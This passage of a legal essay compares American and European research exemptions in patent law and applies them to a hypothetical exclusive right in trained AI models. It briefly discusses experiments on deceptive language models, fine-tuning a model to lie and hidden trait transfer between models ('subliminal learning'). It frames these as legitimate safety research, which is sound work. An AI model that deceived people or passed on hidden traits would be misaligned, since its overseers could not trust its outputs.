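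Duke did win on one piece of equipment, a test stand for the electron gun. The stand was in Duke's laboratory, but it belonged to North Carolina Central University, whose professor held the key that operated it. Madey had no evidence that anyone at Duke had used it during the disputed period.

The appeals court sent the rest of the case back to the trial court with instructions to apply the narrower defence. Duke could still argue that the government had a licence to the patents or had authorised Duke to use them. Madey could revive four claims under state law, including breach of contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal in 2003, and the trial court issued a further ruling in 2004.

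### Why the test catches nearly all university research

The *Madey* court accepted that universities often fund projects with no commercial application. But it reasoned that these projects still further a university's business by educating students and staff, raising the university's standing, and helping it attract grants, students and professors.

Almost any project that a university approves will do at least one of these things. A doctoral student who builds a patented microscope to see whether it works is being educated. A professor who works alone publishes the result, which adds to the university's reputation. An unpublished project may still train a technician. A university could use the defence only by showing that it had allowed an experiment for no institutional reason, which a well-run university rarely does.

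Non-profit status does not help an organisation claim the defence, because the test concerns its ordinary activities, not what it does with surplus money. A charity that exists to study dangerous chemicals is carrying on its legitimate business when it studies one. The defence weakens as an experiment gets closer to the purpose for which donors and taxpayers support the institution. An engineer who builds a patented device at home for fun has a much better claim to the defence.

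The word "solely" narrows the defence further. Researchers usually have several motives, such as curiosity, a career and a hope that the work will be useful. A scientist with all of these could still be experimenting under Story's rule, but would lose the defence under *Madey*, where one practical motive is enough to rule it out.

### Arguments for and against the ruling

Judge Rader's reading of the statute is the best legal argument for a strict rule. Congress gave patent owners the right to stop others from using an invention, and when it wanted to allow certain drug tests in 1984, it wrote an exemption for them. It wrote no such exemption for university research, so a judge who excuses that research is making a choice that Congress could have made.

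The facts of *Madey* also suggest a practical argument for the ruling. A free-electron laser is a research tool, and Madey's patents would be worth very little if universities, his natural customers, could all use one without a licence. The court observed that Duke, like other major research universities, earned substantial revenue from an aggressive patent licensing programme of its own, so it is hard to see why Duke should use Madey's inventions without paying.

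The argument from the text is less decisive than it looks. The statute that Story read in 1813 already forbade people to "make, devise, use, or sell" an invention without consent, and he held that those words had to be interpreted reasonably. Congress has rewritten the patent statute several times since without rejecting his reading. The *Madey* court itself refused to reject the defence entirely, as Rader had. The Supreme Court's remark about intent came from a case on how far a patent extends to near-copies of an invention, and the Federal Circuit saw no unavoidable conflict between that case and the defence.

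Rader's proposal to deal with harmless experiments through damages would leave researchers at legal risk. A court can order an infringer to stop, which ends the research whatever the damages are. *Embrex* also shows that an infringer who causes no provable loss may still owe a royalty and legal fees. The rule would also punish careful researchers, because those who read patents before they start are more likely to be found wilful infringers.

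The point about Madey's customers is persuasive, but it supports a narrower rule than the one the court adopted. It justifies charging a laboratory that uses the patented laser to study something else, but not stopping one that builds the laser to check whether the patent describes it correctly.

Judge Pauline Newman drew this distinction in June 2003, in *Integra v. Merck*. Integra owned patents on short chains of amino acids known as RGD peptides, and Merck had paid the Scripps Research Institute to study related compounds as possible drugs. The Federal Circuit ruled 2–1 that the exemption for regulatory testing did not cover this work, the law firm Pillsbury reported. According to Mondaq's *Is the Experimental Use Defense Dead*, the majority did not rule on the older judge-made defence because Merck had said it was not relevant to its appeal. Newman discussed that defence in her partial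 dissent.

She started from the patent bargain and argued that the public should be able to study what an inventor has published without waiting for the patent to expire. If an owner could forbid such study, the first person to patent something in a field could block attempts to understand it, improve it or design around it. She distinguished this from using a patented tool to study something else, which she did not propose to exempt. She also thought it odd that a project could be exempt during early research and late regulatory testing but infringe in between.

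Under Newman's rule, Duke could have experimented on the laser's design without a licence, but it would have needed one to use the laser as an instrument. Her opinion did not change the law, and *Madey* was not overturned. The Supreme Court set aside the 2003 judgment on grounds concerning the regulatory exemption. When the case returned to the Federal Circuit as *Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd. v. Merck KGaA* (2007), Newman wrote the majority opinion and Rader dissented in part.

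Congress has had chances to enact a general research exemption but has not done so. A 1990 House bill would have let anyone make or use a patented invention solely for research. It excluded inventions whose primary purpose was research, though it would still have let people study those inventions. That bill failed, as did a 2002 bill to exempt research on patented gene sequences. The America Invents Act of 2011, the largest revision of American patent law in half a century, added no general research exemption.

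### What American researchers fall back on

The US Constitution makes states immune from most private lawsuits in federal court, and state universities, unlike Duke, usually share that immunity. In 1992 Congress tried to remove it for patent claims, but the Supreme Court held the attempt invalid in *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999). A patent owner therefore usually cannot collect damages from the University of California, but can ask a court to order the responsible officials to stop infringing. The Court reached the same result on immunity from copyright claims in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020).

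This immunity depends on who uses the patented invention, regardless of why they use it. A state university that copies a patented machine to save money is as safe from damages as one that tests the machine for dangerous faults. A private university running the same tests has no such protection, and neither does a company that works with the state university on the same project.

Section 1498 of the federal judicial code offers a different kind of protection. If someone uses a patented invention for the United States, with the government's authorisation or consent, the patent owner cannot sue that person and must instead sue the government in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The research can therefore continue at the taxpayer's expense. A parallel provision covers copyright.

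*Madey* shows how uncertain this protection is for a university with a research grant. A grant from the Office of Naval Research covered some of Duke's work, and the trial judge dismissed Madey's claims over that work because he thought they belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Madey argued that a grant could never qualify, since it supports the university's own research, unlike a contract to supply the government with goods or services. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument but reversed the dismissal, because the trial judge had not identified any words in the grant that gave the government's consent, or explained how Duke's work was for the United States. A university that wants to rely on section 1498 would do better to have the agency state its consent in the grant before the work begins.

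Duke also argued that the government had a licence to Madey's inventions because it had helped pay for them. Federal law gives the government a licence to many inventions made with its grants, and the government can let others use them on its behalf. But Duke had produced only short notes on the patents that the government had some rights, not the contracts that defined those rights. The court would not assume that the rights extended to Duke.

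In practice, many researchers rely on patent owners not suing. After *Madey*, the Association of American Medical Colleges and others warned the Supreme Court of a chilling effect on research. But Weschler, writing in 2004, found that university science seemed largely unharmed. She attributes this mainly to commercial ties between companies and universities. A company that funds a university's research and hires its graduates has reason to license its patents cheaply or ignore infringement. Lawsuits against universities also attract bad publicity, laboratory infringement is hard to detect, and damages are likely to be small.

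Madey had none of these reasons not to sue. He knew what equipment Duke was running because he had built the laboratory, and his working relationship with the university was over. A developer whose model publicly fails a safety test may be in a similar position. If the researchers used the developer's servers, the developer also has a record of every query.

### An interpretability laboratory under the Madey test

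Suppose Congress gives developers an exclusive right to copy and run their trained models and says nothing about research, and the courts borrow the experimental use defence from patent law. A laboratory at a private university has a grant from the National Science Foundation to study deception in language models. Two of its doctoral students copy a model without the developer's permission. They record its activations while it gives false answers, then switch off components one at a time to see which ones the false answers depend on. They plan to publish the method and do not sell anything, but the developer sues.

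The developer proves that the students copied and ran the model, and the university then has to prove that the defence applies. It can show that it had no commercial purpose, but that is not enough under *Madey*. The project trains two students, will produce papers and helps the laboratory win its next grant, so it is part of the university's legitimate business. The university also has to show that the students acted solely out of curiosity or for amusement, but they wrote in their grant application that they want to help people detect dangerous models, which is a practical aim. The defence therefore fails, and a clearer explanation of why the work matters for safety would weaken it further by giving more evidence of that aim.

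The university's fallbacks are also weak. It is private, so it has no immunity. The grant helps only if Congress extends section 1498 to the new right and the agency consented to the infringement. The students might have a defence if they ran the experiment at home, on their own computers and purely for fun.

A company that developers or insurers pay to test models would have an even weaker defence. Its work is commercial, so a court would reject the defence without needing the legitimate business test.

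### What a drafter should take from the American cases

A statute that creates an exclusive right in trained models should state the research exemption expressly. Story may have thought it obvious that patent law did not punish scientists, but the patent statute contained no such exception. Each later court relied on the previous court's description of the defence, and these descriptions became narrower. Safety testers would have benefited most from Story's protection for people who check an inventor's claims, but courts had dropped it from their usual statement of the defence long before *Madey*.

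The exemption should not depend on the researcher being a university or a non-profit. The *Madey* court had good reason to give little weight to Duke's non-profit status, since a non-profit can harm an owner as much as a competitor can. If a charity distilled a closed model and gave the result away, the developer would still lose its customers. Limiting the exemption to universities would also leave out independent researchers and the commercial firms that do much of the testing.

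Tests of motive cause a different problem, because a rule that excludes anyone with a commercial or professional reason for an experiment excludes nearly everyone competent to run it. The word "solely" makes this worse, since a developer can almost always find a second motive. But a drafter cannot ignore purpose, because a safety tester and someone distilling the model may send the same queries. Instead of testing motive, the statute could base the exemption on what the experiment was designed to find out and what the researchers did with the results. A court can judge both from the test plan, the records and any resulting model, without inquiring into why the researchers did the work.

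The statute should also assign the burden of proof. It is reasonable to make the tester show that an experiment was designed to study the model's behaviour or internal workings, because the tester has the records. If the developer then alleges that the experiment was a cover for building a competing product, the developer should have to prove it. Otherwise the tester would have to prove that it had no hidden purpose, which even an honest laboratory may be unable to do.

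## Separating research on a thing from research with it: the European exemptions

Under most European patent statutes, anyone, even the owner's competitors, may do research on a patented invention, but they need a licence to do research with it. European judges therefore look mainly at what an experiment investigates, whereas the judges in *Madey* looked at the university's reasons for running it.

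### A formula from a treaty that never took effect

The usual European wording comes from the Community Patent Convention, a treaty that European governments signed in December 1975 to create a single patent for the common market. The treaty never came into force, but Germany and other signatories aligned their own statutes with it, as WIPO's *Research Exception in Germany* explains. The German clause took effect on 1 January 1981. Britain adopted nearly identical words in its Patents Act 1977.

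Article 27(b) of the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court repeats the formula, exempting acts done "for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter" of the patented invention. The court opened in June 2023 and hears patent cases for most EU countries. Britain is not a member, so British rulings do not bind the court.

*A guide to the UPC and the UP*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, divides the clause into two conditions. The act must be experimental, and it must relate to the subject matter of the patented invention. A laboratory that uses a patented centrifuge to prepare blood samples for an experiment meets the first condition but not the second, because it is not experimenting on the centrifuge.

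Neither condition excludes companies. The full article, quoted on the European Patent Office's page *Limitations of the effects of a patent*, has a separate clause for acts done "privately and for non-commercial purposes". The drafters required a non-commercial purpose in that clause but not in the research clause, so a court has good reason to let businesses rely on the research clause.

The Unified Patent Court does not appear to have yet given a leading ruling on Article 27(b). Grünecker's (2026) review of the court's main cases includes the appeal decision in *Boehringer Ingelheim v. Zentiva*, but that case concerned the neighbouring exemption for regulatory testing. It is also unclear how far the agreement changes national law. According to Wolters Kluwer, lawyers disagree about whether the member states meant to harmonise the limits on older European patents, which take effect country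 by country. National judgments therefore remain the best guide to the formula.

### Germany: a company may experiment for profit

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, decided the most important cases. *Clinical Trials I* concerned interferon-gamma, a protein that helps to regulate the immune system. One company held the exclusive German licence under a patent on a genetically engineered version. A competitor obtained the protein from abroad and made it into Polyferon, a drug approved in Germany for rheumatoid arthritis. The competitor had a compulsory licence, which is official permission to use a patent without its owner's consent, for that approved use. But it and its partners also ran clinical trials to test whether the drug helped with other diseases, and the exclusive licensee tried to stop them.

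In July 1995 the Federal Court of Justice reversed a lower appeal court's ruling for the licensee and allowed the trials. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2000), which later reviewed the judgment, the judges reasoned that patents exist to promote technical progress, so a patent should not block trials that serve it. They also reasoned that researchers can learn what a genetically engineered drug does in people only by giving it to people. The companies' hope of winning approval for the new uses did not count against them, since German drug law permitted such trials only if approval was the aim. The court's official headnote, translated in the EPO's *Klinische Versuche* (1997), confirms that such further objectives do not limit the right to test.

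Eighteen days before that judgment, the Dutch Supreme Court took a narrower view in *ARS v. Organon*. The Dutch statute exempts only acts "solely serving for research on the patented subject matter". WIPO reports that under this ruling a commercial company can use the exemption, but not for research with a commercial purpose, such as clinical trials. The word "solely" therefore created problems for researchers in Europe too, even though the statute covers only research on the invention.

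The German court went further in *Clinical Trials II* in 1997, holding that a company may test how effective a patented substance is, and how well patients tolerate it, to get its own product approved. According to the headnote in EPO's *Klinische Versuche II* (1997), neither a commercial aim nor a plan to exploit the results makes the tests an infringement. Bird & Bird note that the commercial motive can even be "overwhelming", in the court's word. Under *Madey*, a much weaker commercial motive is enough to defeat the American defence.

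The court does not exempt tests that have no bearing on the invention's technical content, that are larger than their purpose justifies, or that the experimenter intends to disrupt the owner's sales. A drug company that needs 300 patients for a statistically sound trial can supply the drug to 300, but it would struggle to justify supplying 30,000 as an experiment. WIPO adds that the exemption does not cover studies that only measure demand, acceptable prices or distribution options.

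A safety tester could easily satisfy most of these limits, but the one about disrupting sales is risky. A red team that finds a model will help with a cyberattack may cost the developer customers by publishing the result. The developer could claim that the team ran the test to hurt its business. An AI statute that borrows this limit should state that publishing a genuine finding is not disruption, however much it reduces sales.

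### Why the German courts did not require payment

The licensee in *Clinical Trials I* complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the broad reading of the exemption deprived it of property. The association of research-based drug companies supported the licensee, warning that imitators would benefit while innovative companies lost the revenue they needed to recover their investment and pay for new research.

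The Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up the complaint in 2000. It agreed that a patent is property, but held that the legislature may define its limits for the public good. It reasoned that the owner's losses from a properly limited trial would normally be small, and that making researchers pay for a trial whose outcome nobody knows would obstruct research. An experimenter who commercialised the substance under cover of a trial could not rely on the exemption.

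The judges also explained how the owner could still be paid. If a competitor experiments on a patented drug without paying and discovers that it treats a second disease, the competitor may patent that use. But it cannot sell the drug for that use without the consent of the drug's patent owner, who can charge for giving it.

This reasoning works because the new treatment still contains the patented drug. But a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs does not contain the teacher's weights. If an exclusive right covers only copying and running those weights, someone can create the student under a research exemption and then sell it without paying the teacher's owner. A legislature could restore the German balance by extending the right to commercial use of the student. The owner would then have less reason to oppose an exemption for the experiment that created the student.

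### Britain: discovering something as against proving it to others

British courts have focused more on the word "experimental". In *Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985), Stauffer wanted to run field trials of a herbicide called Touchdown, which Monsanto said infringed its patent. The Court of Appeal held that a trial is an experiment if it is designed to discover something unknown or test a hypothesis. According to Newton Media's *Experimental use exemptions in the UK*, this includes finding out whether an invention that works in one set of conditions will work in others, such as a different soil. But the court excluded trials meant to show a customer or an official body that a product works as its maker claims.

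The Court of Appeal applied the same rule in *Auchinloss*, where a supplier had sent samples of a product called CDB 63 to the agriculture ministry for official approval. As CMS's *Adventitious infringement; purposive construction; unclear claims; and experimental use* explains, the court held that this was not an experiment because the supplier was seeking approval, not trying to discover anything.

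The British rule suits a salesman's demonstration but is awkward for safety testing. An AI evaluator who spends a week looking for unknown ways to make a model write malicious software is experimenting under *Monsanto*. If a regulator then asks the evaluator to run a standard set of 500 prompts and certify that the model refuses them, the evaluator is gathering information to satisfy an official body, even though this work protects the public at least as directly. Parliament faced a similar gap for medicines. The law firm D Young & Co welcomed a government proposal to exempt trials of innovative drugs, and since October 2014 the statute has treated any act done for a medicinal product assessment as experimental.

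In *CoreValve v. Edwards* (2009), Edwards had a patent on an artificial heart valve mounted on a collapsible scaffold, or stent, that doctors could insert through a blood vessel without opening the chest. CoreValve supplied a competing valve to selected European hospitals as part of a clinical programme and charged a substantial price for each one. CoreValve said it was gathering information on long-term safety, side effects and the training of doctors.

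The judge found that CoreValve's valve did not infringe, because its stent was bulbous at one end and the patent described a roughly cylindrical one. He discussed the experimental defence anyway. UNCTAD's *CoreValve Inc v Edwards Lifesciences AG & Anor. EWHC 6 (Pat) (2009)* (2020) lists the purposes he identified for CoreValve's activities: to build confidence in the product, to earn immediate revenue, and to learn about its medical uses and possible improvements. Learning was not the main purpose, so the defence would have failed. He did not want every company that sells a product to escape liability by claiming to learn something from the sales.

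This test depends on the "preponderant", or main, purpose, so it is more forgiving than the American word "solely". A company can have several motives as long as it is mainly trying to learn. But the judge's concern about revenue needs care when the experimenter is a testing firm, because payment alone is weak evidence of whether the work is an experiment. CoreValve earned money by supplying the valve to patients, whom Edwards wanted as customers. A firm that an insurer pays to probe a model earns money from its report and does not sell anyone the model.

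British courts have also refused to treat ordinary commercial systems as experiments. In *Meter-Tech v. British Gas* (2016), the owner of a patent on prepayment metering and its licensee sued over three existing smart-meter systems. British Gas argued that all three were experimental use, but lost on each, according to 11 South Square's *Meter-Tech Llc & Anor v British Gas Trading Ltd [2016] EWHC 2278*. It still avoided liability because the patent was invalid.

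### How Duke might have lost in Europe

UNCTAD describes the British approach as much broader than *Madey*. Under the European formula, Duke would not have had to show that its physicists acted out of idle curiosity, and any benefit to the university's reputation would have been irrelevant.

Duke could still have lost under the European formula, which makes much the same distinction as Judge Newman did in *Integra*. It would exempt a physicist who varied the patented electron gun to learn how it worked, but not a chemist who used the beam to study a protein. The Federal Circuit had no reason to sort Duke's experiments this way, because its test depended on the university's business. If Duke mostly used the equipment as a light source for other research, a European court would have reached much the same result as *Madey*.

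The difference between the rules matters more for the interpretability laboratory in the earlier example, where students studied the model itself by recording its activations and switching off its components. If Article 27(b) applied to an exclusive right in trained models, the students' stated aim of helping people detect dangerous models would no longer count against them.

### Why research tools are outside the exemption

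The case for charging a chemist but not a physicist is economic. Suppose a company spends $5 million developing a patented microscope attachment, and 200 laboratories would each pay $50,000 for it, or $10 million in total. If the law lets 180 of them build the attachment for their research without paying, the company can earn at most $1 million from the other 20. Some exempt laboratories would still buy one because it is difficult to build, but the company could not count on that. It might not develop the attachment, or might keep it secret and use it only in its own laboratories.

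An exemption for research on the attachment costs the company much less. A rival may build one or two copies to see how it works, but a biologist who needs the attachment every day still has to buy it. The rival might then design a better attachment and take the company's customers, but patent law is supposed to encourage that kind of competition.

The opposing argument is that some tools have no substitute. If the owner of a patented gene sequence refuses to license it, other laboratories may be unable to study the disease it is involved in. Scientists can also face many small claims at once, since one experiment may use a dozen patented materials from a dozen owners. These problems justify some limit on an owner's power to refuse a license, though not necessarily free use.

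In 2005, when Belgium implemented the EU directive on biotechnology patents, it extended its exemption to acts done for scientific purposes "on and/or with" the patented invention. A Belgian university can therefore rely on national law when it uses a patented tool to study something else. Because the exemption covers research both on and with an invention, only the phrase "scientific purposes" separates exempt research from commercial use. The university may have less protection if the patent owner sues in the Unified Patent Court, because Article 27(b) does not contain the words "or with".

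Switzerland separates research on an invention from research with it more carefully. Its exemption allows research to gain knowledge about the invention, including its uses, and, as quoted by WIPO, "any scientific research concerning the subject-matter of the invention". Anyone who wants to use a patented biotechnological invention as a research tool has a right to a non-exclusive licence under Article 40b of the Swiss Patents Act. The researcher must first try to agree reasonable terms with the owner. If that fails, a court can grant the licence and set the owner's fee.

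### American proposals for a paid right to use tools

American scholars have proposed other ways to separate the two kinds of research. Rebecca Eisenberg, in *Patents and the Progress of Science* (1989), would exempt anyone who uses an invention to check whether the patent describes it adequately and makes valid claims. She would not exempt a researcher who is an ordinary customer for an invention sold mainly to researchers. For research in the invention's own field that might improve it or find an alternative, she would stop the patent owner from getting a court order to end the work, but might let a court award a reasonable royalty afterwards.

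Janice Mueller's *No "Dilettante Affair"* (2001) concentrates on biomedical tools that researchers cannot readily buy or license on reasonable terms. She would let them use such a tool without permission and later pay a "reach-through" royalty, based on sales of any product they develop with it. A laboratory whose experiments fail would therefore owe little or nothing.

Katherine Strandburg, in *What Does the Public Get?* (2004), would fully exempt research on an invention. She would give the owner of a research tool a period of complete control, then a period in which researchers could use the tool under a compulsory licence. The owner could charge early customers whatever they would pay but could not shut out later researchers.

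These schemes fit AI models unevenly. Strandburg's first period could easily outlast a model that its developer replaces within a year or two. Mueller's royalty would be close to zero for a safety test, because a report on a dangerous fault has no sales. Her scheme would in effect exempt testers while charging a company that used the model to develop a drug. Eisenberg's rule on customers would protect a developer that sells laboratories a specialised model, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Swiss solution would let a laboratory use a model as a tool at a fair price, but a licence to use the weights is of little use if the developer has not given the laboratory a copy.

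The market argument is also weaker for a general-purpose chatbot than for a microscope attachment, because academic researchers are a small part of the chatbot's market. The argument is strongest when the researcher works for a rival. AI companies use models to write code, produce training examples and grade other models. An exemption with the Belgian words "or with" could let a company do all this with a competitor's model for free, if it persuaded a court that its research was scientific.

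### Software and the right to decompile

Article 27(k) of the Unified Patent Court Agreement deals with a different problem, which arises when one law permits an act that another forbids. In EU copyright law, Article 5 of the software directive lets a lawful user of a computer program observe, study and test how it functions while running it in the ordinary way, to work out the ideas behind it. Article 6 lets the user decompile the program, or translate its machine code back into a form a programmer can read, when this is indispensable for making another program work with it.

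A patent on the program's method could have made these rights useless, since running the program also carries out the method. Article 27(k), in the EPO's text, prevents this by exempting both the acts that the directive allows and the use of the information obtained. A programmer who stays within the directive's limits can therefore decompile a program to learn its file format and build a compatible product without infringing the copyright or the patent.

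A person who decompiles a program may examine only the parts needed for compatibility, and may not use the information to create a substantially similar program. But the directive voids any contract term that contradicts the right to decompile or to observe and test. A software company therefore cannot remove these rights through its terms of use, the method AI developers often use to restrict testing.

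The directive would not give AI researchers all they need. An ablation experiment has nothing to do with compatibility, and altering a program goes beyond observing it in ordinary use. It is also uncertain whether a file of weights, which no programmer wrote, counts as a computer program. Drafters can still use the technique of Article 27(k). A statute can list the acts a researcher may do under one right, then provide that the owner of another right cannot stop those acts.

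### Which experiments on a model are clearly research on it?

Under the European distinction, much interpretability work clearly counts as research on a model. A researcher who records a model's activations, finds a pattern linked to false answers and alters that pattern is studying the model. German law defines an experiment as any planned action for gaining knowledge, which covers this work because it yields knowledge of how the model works. Testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Welsh as reliably as in English also fits *Monsanto*, since it investigates whether safeguards known to work in one set of conditions work in another.

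Using one model to grade another is usually research with the grader. Suppose a laboratory gives a commercial model 20,000 answers from a new system and asks it to score each for honesty. The scores measure the new system, and the laboratory is an ordinary customer of the grader's owner. If the laboratory instead submits answers that human experts have already scored, to see whether the grader favours answers in its own style, it is doing research on the grader. The owner might see similar queries in the same volume either way. The laboratory's test plan would show the difference, because only the second experiment needs the experts' scores.

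Fine-tuning a model to study deception also looks like research on the model, even though it changes the weights. Australia's patent statute supports that reading, because its list of experimental purposes, which WIPO reproduces, includes determining an invention's properties and "improving or modifying the invention". For example, researchers might train a model on examples of flattery and then check whether it has also become more willing to lie. They would learn how the model's honesty depends on its training, which they could not learn without changing the weights.

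A developer might reply that the altered model is a different model, which the researchers made themselves. The *CoreValve* judge did hold that an exemption for research on one invention does not cover experiments relating to another. A drafter can avoid the dispute by defining the subject of the research to include altered versions that researchers make for the experiment. Otherwise a laboratory could lose the exemption by changing the model too much, even though exposing a fault may require large changes.

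### Where the distinction breaks down

The same experiment can be both research on a model and research with it. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes a model to lie reliably, then uses it to compare five methods of detecting lies. The laboratory is evaluating the methods, and the model is the test subject, like a mouse bred to develop tumours and used to test a cancer drug. A patent owner would call the drug test research with the mouse. But the laboratory also learns how this model represents a lie, and it may need a method that detects lies in this model to find out whether the original model is safe.

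A patent ends with claims, numbered statements that define the invention, and courts can use them to distinguish research on the invention from research with it. According to WIPO, German judges ask whether the technical teaching of the claim is the object of the experiment. A trained model has no claims to guide a court, so its subject matter could mean its particular weights, the behaviour they produce, or the way language models work in general. Under the narrowest meaning, a scientist who picks an open-weight model for convenience and uses it to study a trait common to all such models is using a research tool.

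Experiments with several models raise the same difficulty. IPcopy's *Does every experiment need a test tube* (2012) asked whether engineers may combine different companies' patented communications technologies to find the best overall standard, and found the answer unclear under *Monsanto*. A laboratory that puts models from four developers in a simulated market to see whether they collude is studying the group, but it also learns about each model, because it can swap one for another and see whether the collusion stops. A sensible statute would exempt a laboratory that designed its experiment to produce findings about the protected models' behaviour, even if the laboratory also expected to learn something else.

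Training one model on another's outputs is the hardest case to classify. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any with an obvious connection to the preference and trained a student model on the rest. The student also came to prefer owls, but only when it started from the same underlying model as the teacher or a closely matched one. This matters for safety because a harmful trait might pass between models in data that looks harmless.

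The experiment investigates what the teacher's outputs contain, so it is research on the teacher, but it is also distillation. A company that wants a cheap copy of a rival's coding model could accurately describe its project as a study of how coding ability passes from teacher to student. The distinction between research on a thing and research with it cannot separate the two projects, because both set out to study the training of the student.

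The German limit on scale helps separate research on a model from research with it. An experimenter who wants to know whether one model can pass a preference for owls to another through numbers can use a small student model and stop when the effect is measurable. A company that trains a large student on millions of worked programming problems has to explain why a smaller student would not answer its question. But scale alone is not enough, because some traits may appear only in large models, and even an honest experiment can produce a student worth selling.

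The research clause in Article 27(b) has no rule for such a by-product. Wolters Kluwer criticise the clause for offering patent owners no safeguards, and contrast it with the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Under that exception, research organisations must have lawful access to the material and store their copies securely, and may keep the copies for scientific research, including checking results. A similar condition on the student would let the laboratory keep it for replication but prevent anyone from using it in a product.

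## Tying the exemption to a regulator: the American rule for drug testing

German courts let a company test a patented drug to get its own product approved, because they treat the test as research on the drug. Congress allowed similar testing in 1984, but it left the narrow experimental use defence as it was and wrote a separate exemption for work that produces information for a regulator.

### How approval time lengthened the monopoly

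Roche's patent on the active ingredient of Dalmane issued on 17 January 1967 and expired on 17 January 1984. A company that wanted to sell a copy first needed the FDA's approval, which could take more than two years. Bolar wanted to run the tests for approval before the patent expired, but the Federal Circuit held that the tests would infringe the patent.

If Bolar had obeyed that rule, started testing on the day the patent expired and received approval two years later, it could not have sold the drug before January 1986. A 17-year patent would have kept it off the market for 19 years, the last two because of the approval process.

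Companies that developed new drugs had their own complaint about that process. From 1938 until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug unless the FDA rejected its application within 60 days. Amendments in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it. By the early 1980s, meeting these requirements took seven to ten years on average, according to a study cited in the *Roche* opinion. Most of the testing came after the patent issued, so an owner might have only seven years of protection left when sales began. An owner could recover some of the lost time by suing to stop generic tests.

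The judges in *Roche* left both complaints to Congress, which already had a bill to speed up generic drugs and another to restore lost patent time. Five months later, Congress enacted both ideas in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act after its sponsors.

### What each side received

Generic companies received the testing exemption in section 271(e)(1) and a shorter application for approval. A generic company no longer has to repeat the original trials if it shows that its product has the same active ingredient as the approved drug and is bioequivalent to it. Bioequivalent means that the ingredient reaches the patient's bloodstream at about the same rate and in the same amount.

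Patent owners received patent extensions. USPTO's *Patent Term Extension for Delays at other Agencies under 35 U.S.C. 156* (2024) describes the testing exemption as what Congress required in return. The Act also gave companies five years of data exclusivity for a new active ingredient, during which competitors generally cannot rely on the original company's trial data.

FDA's *Small Business Assistance* explains how to calculate the extension. The testing phase runs from the start of permission for human trials to the application for approval, and the approval phase runs from the application to the approval. Only time after the patent issues counts, and the agency subtracts any time the company wasted. The formula is then:

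extension = half of the testing phase + all of the approval phase

The extension cannot exceed five years or leave the owner with more than 14 years of patent protection after the drug's approval. An owner who qualifies for a five-year extension but still has ten years of patent left at approval gets only four. Under the U.S. Code's *Extension of patent term*, a patent on a product covers only the product's approved uses during the extra years.

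In a hypothetical example, a drug's developer applies for a patent on 1 January 2000. The patent issues three years later and expires on 1 January 2020, 20 years after the application. Human trials begin in January 2004. The developer applies for approval of the drug in January 2010 and receives it in January 2012, with eight years of the patent left.

The testing phase lasted six years, so the developer can count three of them. Adding the two years of the approval phase gives five, which is the maximum. The patent now expires in January 2025, 13 years after approval and within the 14-year cap. If a generic company needs three years for its own tests and approval, the two halves of the bargain produce these dates:

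| Rule | Patent expires | Generic can arrive | Developer's years without a generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exemption nor extension | January 2020 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Exemption only | January 2020 | January 2020 | 8 |
| Extension only | January 2025 | January 2028 | 16 |
| Both, as in the 1984 Act | January 2025 | January 2025 | 13 |

The developer of this drug does better under the Act than under the old law, because the extension adds five years and the exemption removes only three. A drug with 14 or more years of patent left at approval gets no extension, so its generic competitors arrive three years sooner. According to Romero's *What About Generics?* (2017), a brand-name drug typically has about 13 years before it faces generic competition.

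Patients gained from having more generics as well as from getting them sooner. Before the Act, 35% of top-selling drugs faced generic competition after their patents expired, and by the time of a review about 25 years later almost all did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act*. The exemption explains only part of this increase, since the shorter application also made generics much cheaper to develop.

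### Suing before the first sale

The exemption made it harder to resolve patent disputes early. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether a drug's patents are valid or cover a particular generic version. A patent owner could once have sued over the generic company's tests, but under the exemption those tests no longer infringed. Without another rule, the owner would have had to wait until the generic company was ready to sell before suing.

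Congress therefore made the generic company's application itself an act of infringement if the company wants to sell before the patent expires. The Supreme Court later called this infringement "highly artificial", because nobody has sold anything yet.

The developer of the original drug gives the FDA a list of its patents. A generic applicant must then state either that no patent is listed or, for each listed patent, that it has expired, that the applicant will wait for it to expire, or that it is invalid or not infringed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* (2019), an applicant who states that a patent is invalid or not infringed must notify the patent's owner, who has 45 days to sue.

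If the owner does not sue in time, the FDA can approve the generic immediately. If the owner sues, the FDA generally has to wait until the applicant wins, the patent expires or 30 months pass. The Congressional Research Service's *The “Hatch-Waxman” Act* calls this delay the 30-month stay. The owner can collect damages only if the applicant sells the drug. To encourage challenges to weak patents, the Act gives the first challenger 180 days of market exclusivity.

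In the invented example, a generic company that considers the patent invalid could finish its tests and notify the patent owner in January 2021. If the owner sued, the FDA could approve the generic in about July 2023 even if the case were still pending. The company could then start selling the drug 18 months before the patent expired, though it would risk paying damages if it later lost the case.

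The U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* bars courts from granting an injunction against anything the exemption allows, so a patent owner cannot use a lawsuit to interrupt the tests.

### What the words of section 271(e)(1) require

The exemption covers making, using, selling, offering to sell and importing a patented invention, so a company can buy a patented compound from a supplier abroad, as Bolar did, instead of making it. But any of these acts must be "solely for uses reasonably related to the development and submission of information" under a particular kind of law.

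The *Madey* court applied the word "solely" to the researcher's motives, but in section 271(e)(1) the word applies to uses. A generic company tests a drug to make money, but the test is still a use related to an FDA submission. According to Klarquist's *Patent Defenses*, in a 2024 case over two product samples an employee had carried into the country, the Federal Circuit found the reason for importing them irrelevant.

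"Reasonably related" is a looser standard than "required by" would be. A test meets it if a sensible person planning the test would have expected it to help produce the kind of information the FDA considers, even if the FDA did not order the test and the result was not useful.

"Development and submission" covers the laboratory work as well as the filing. Because "and" joins the two, the work must relate to a prospective filing. A scientist who develops information without planning a filing meets only half of the condition.

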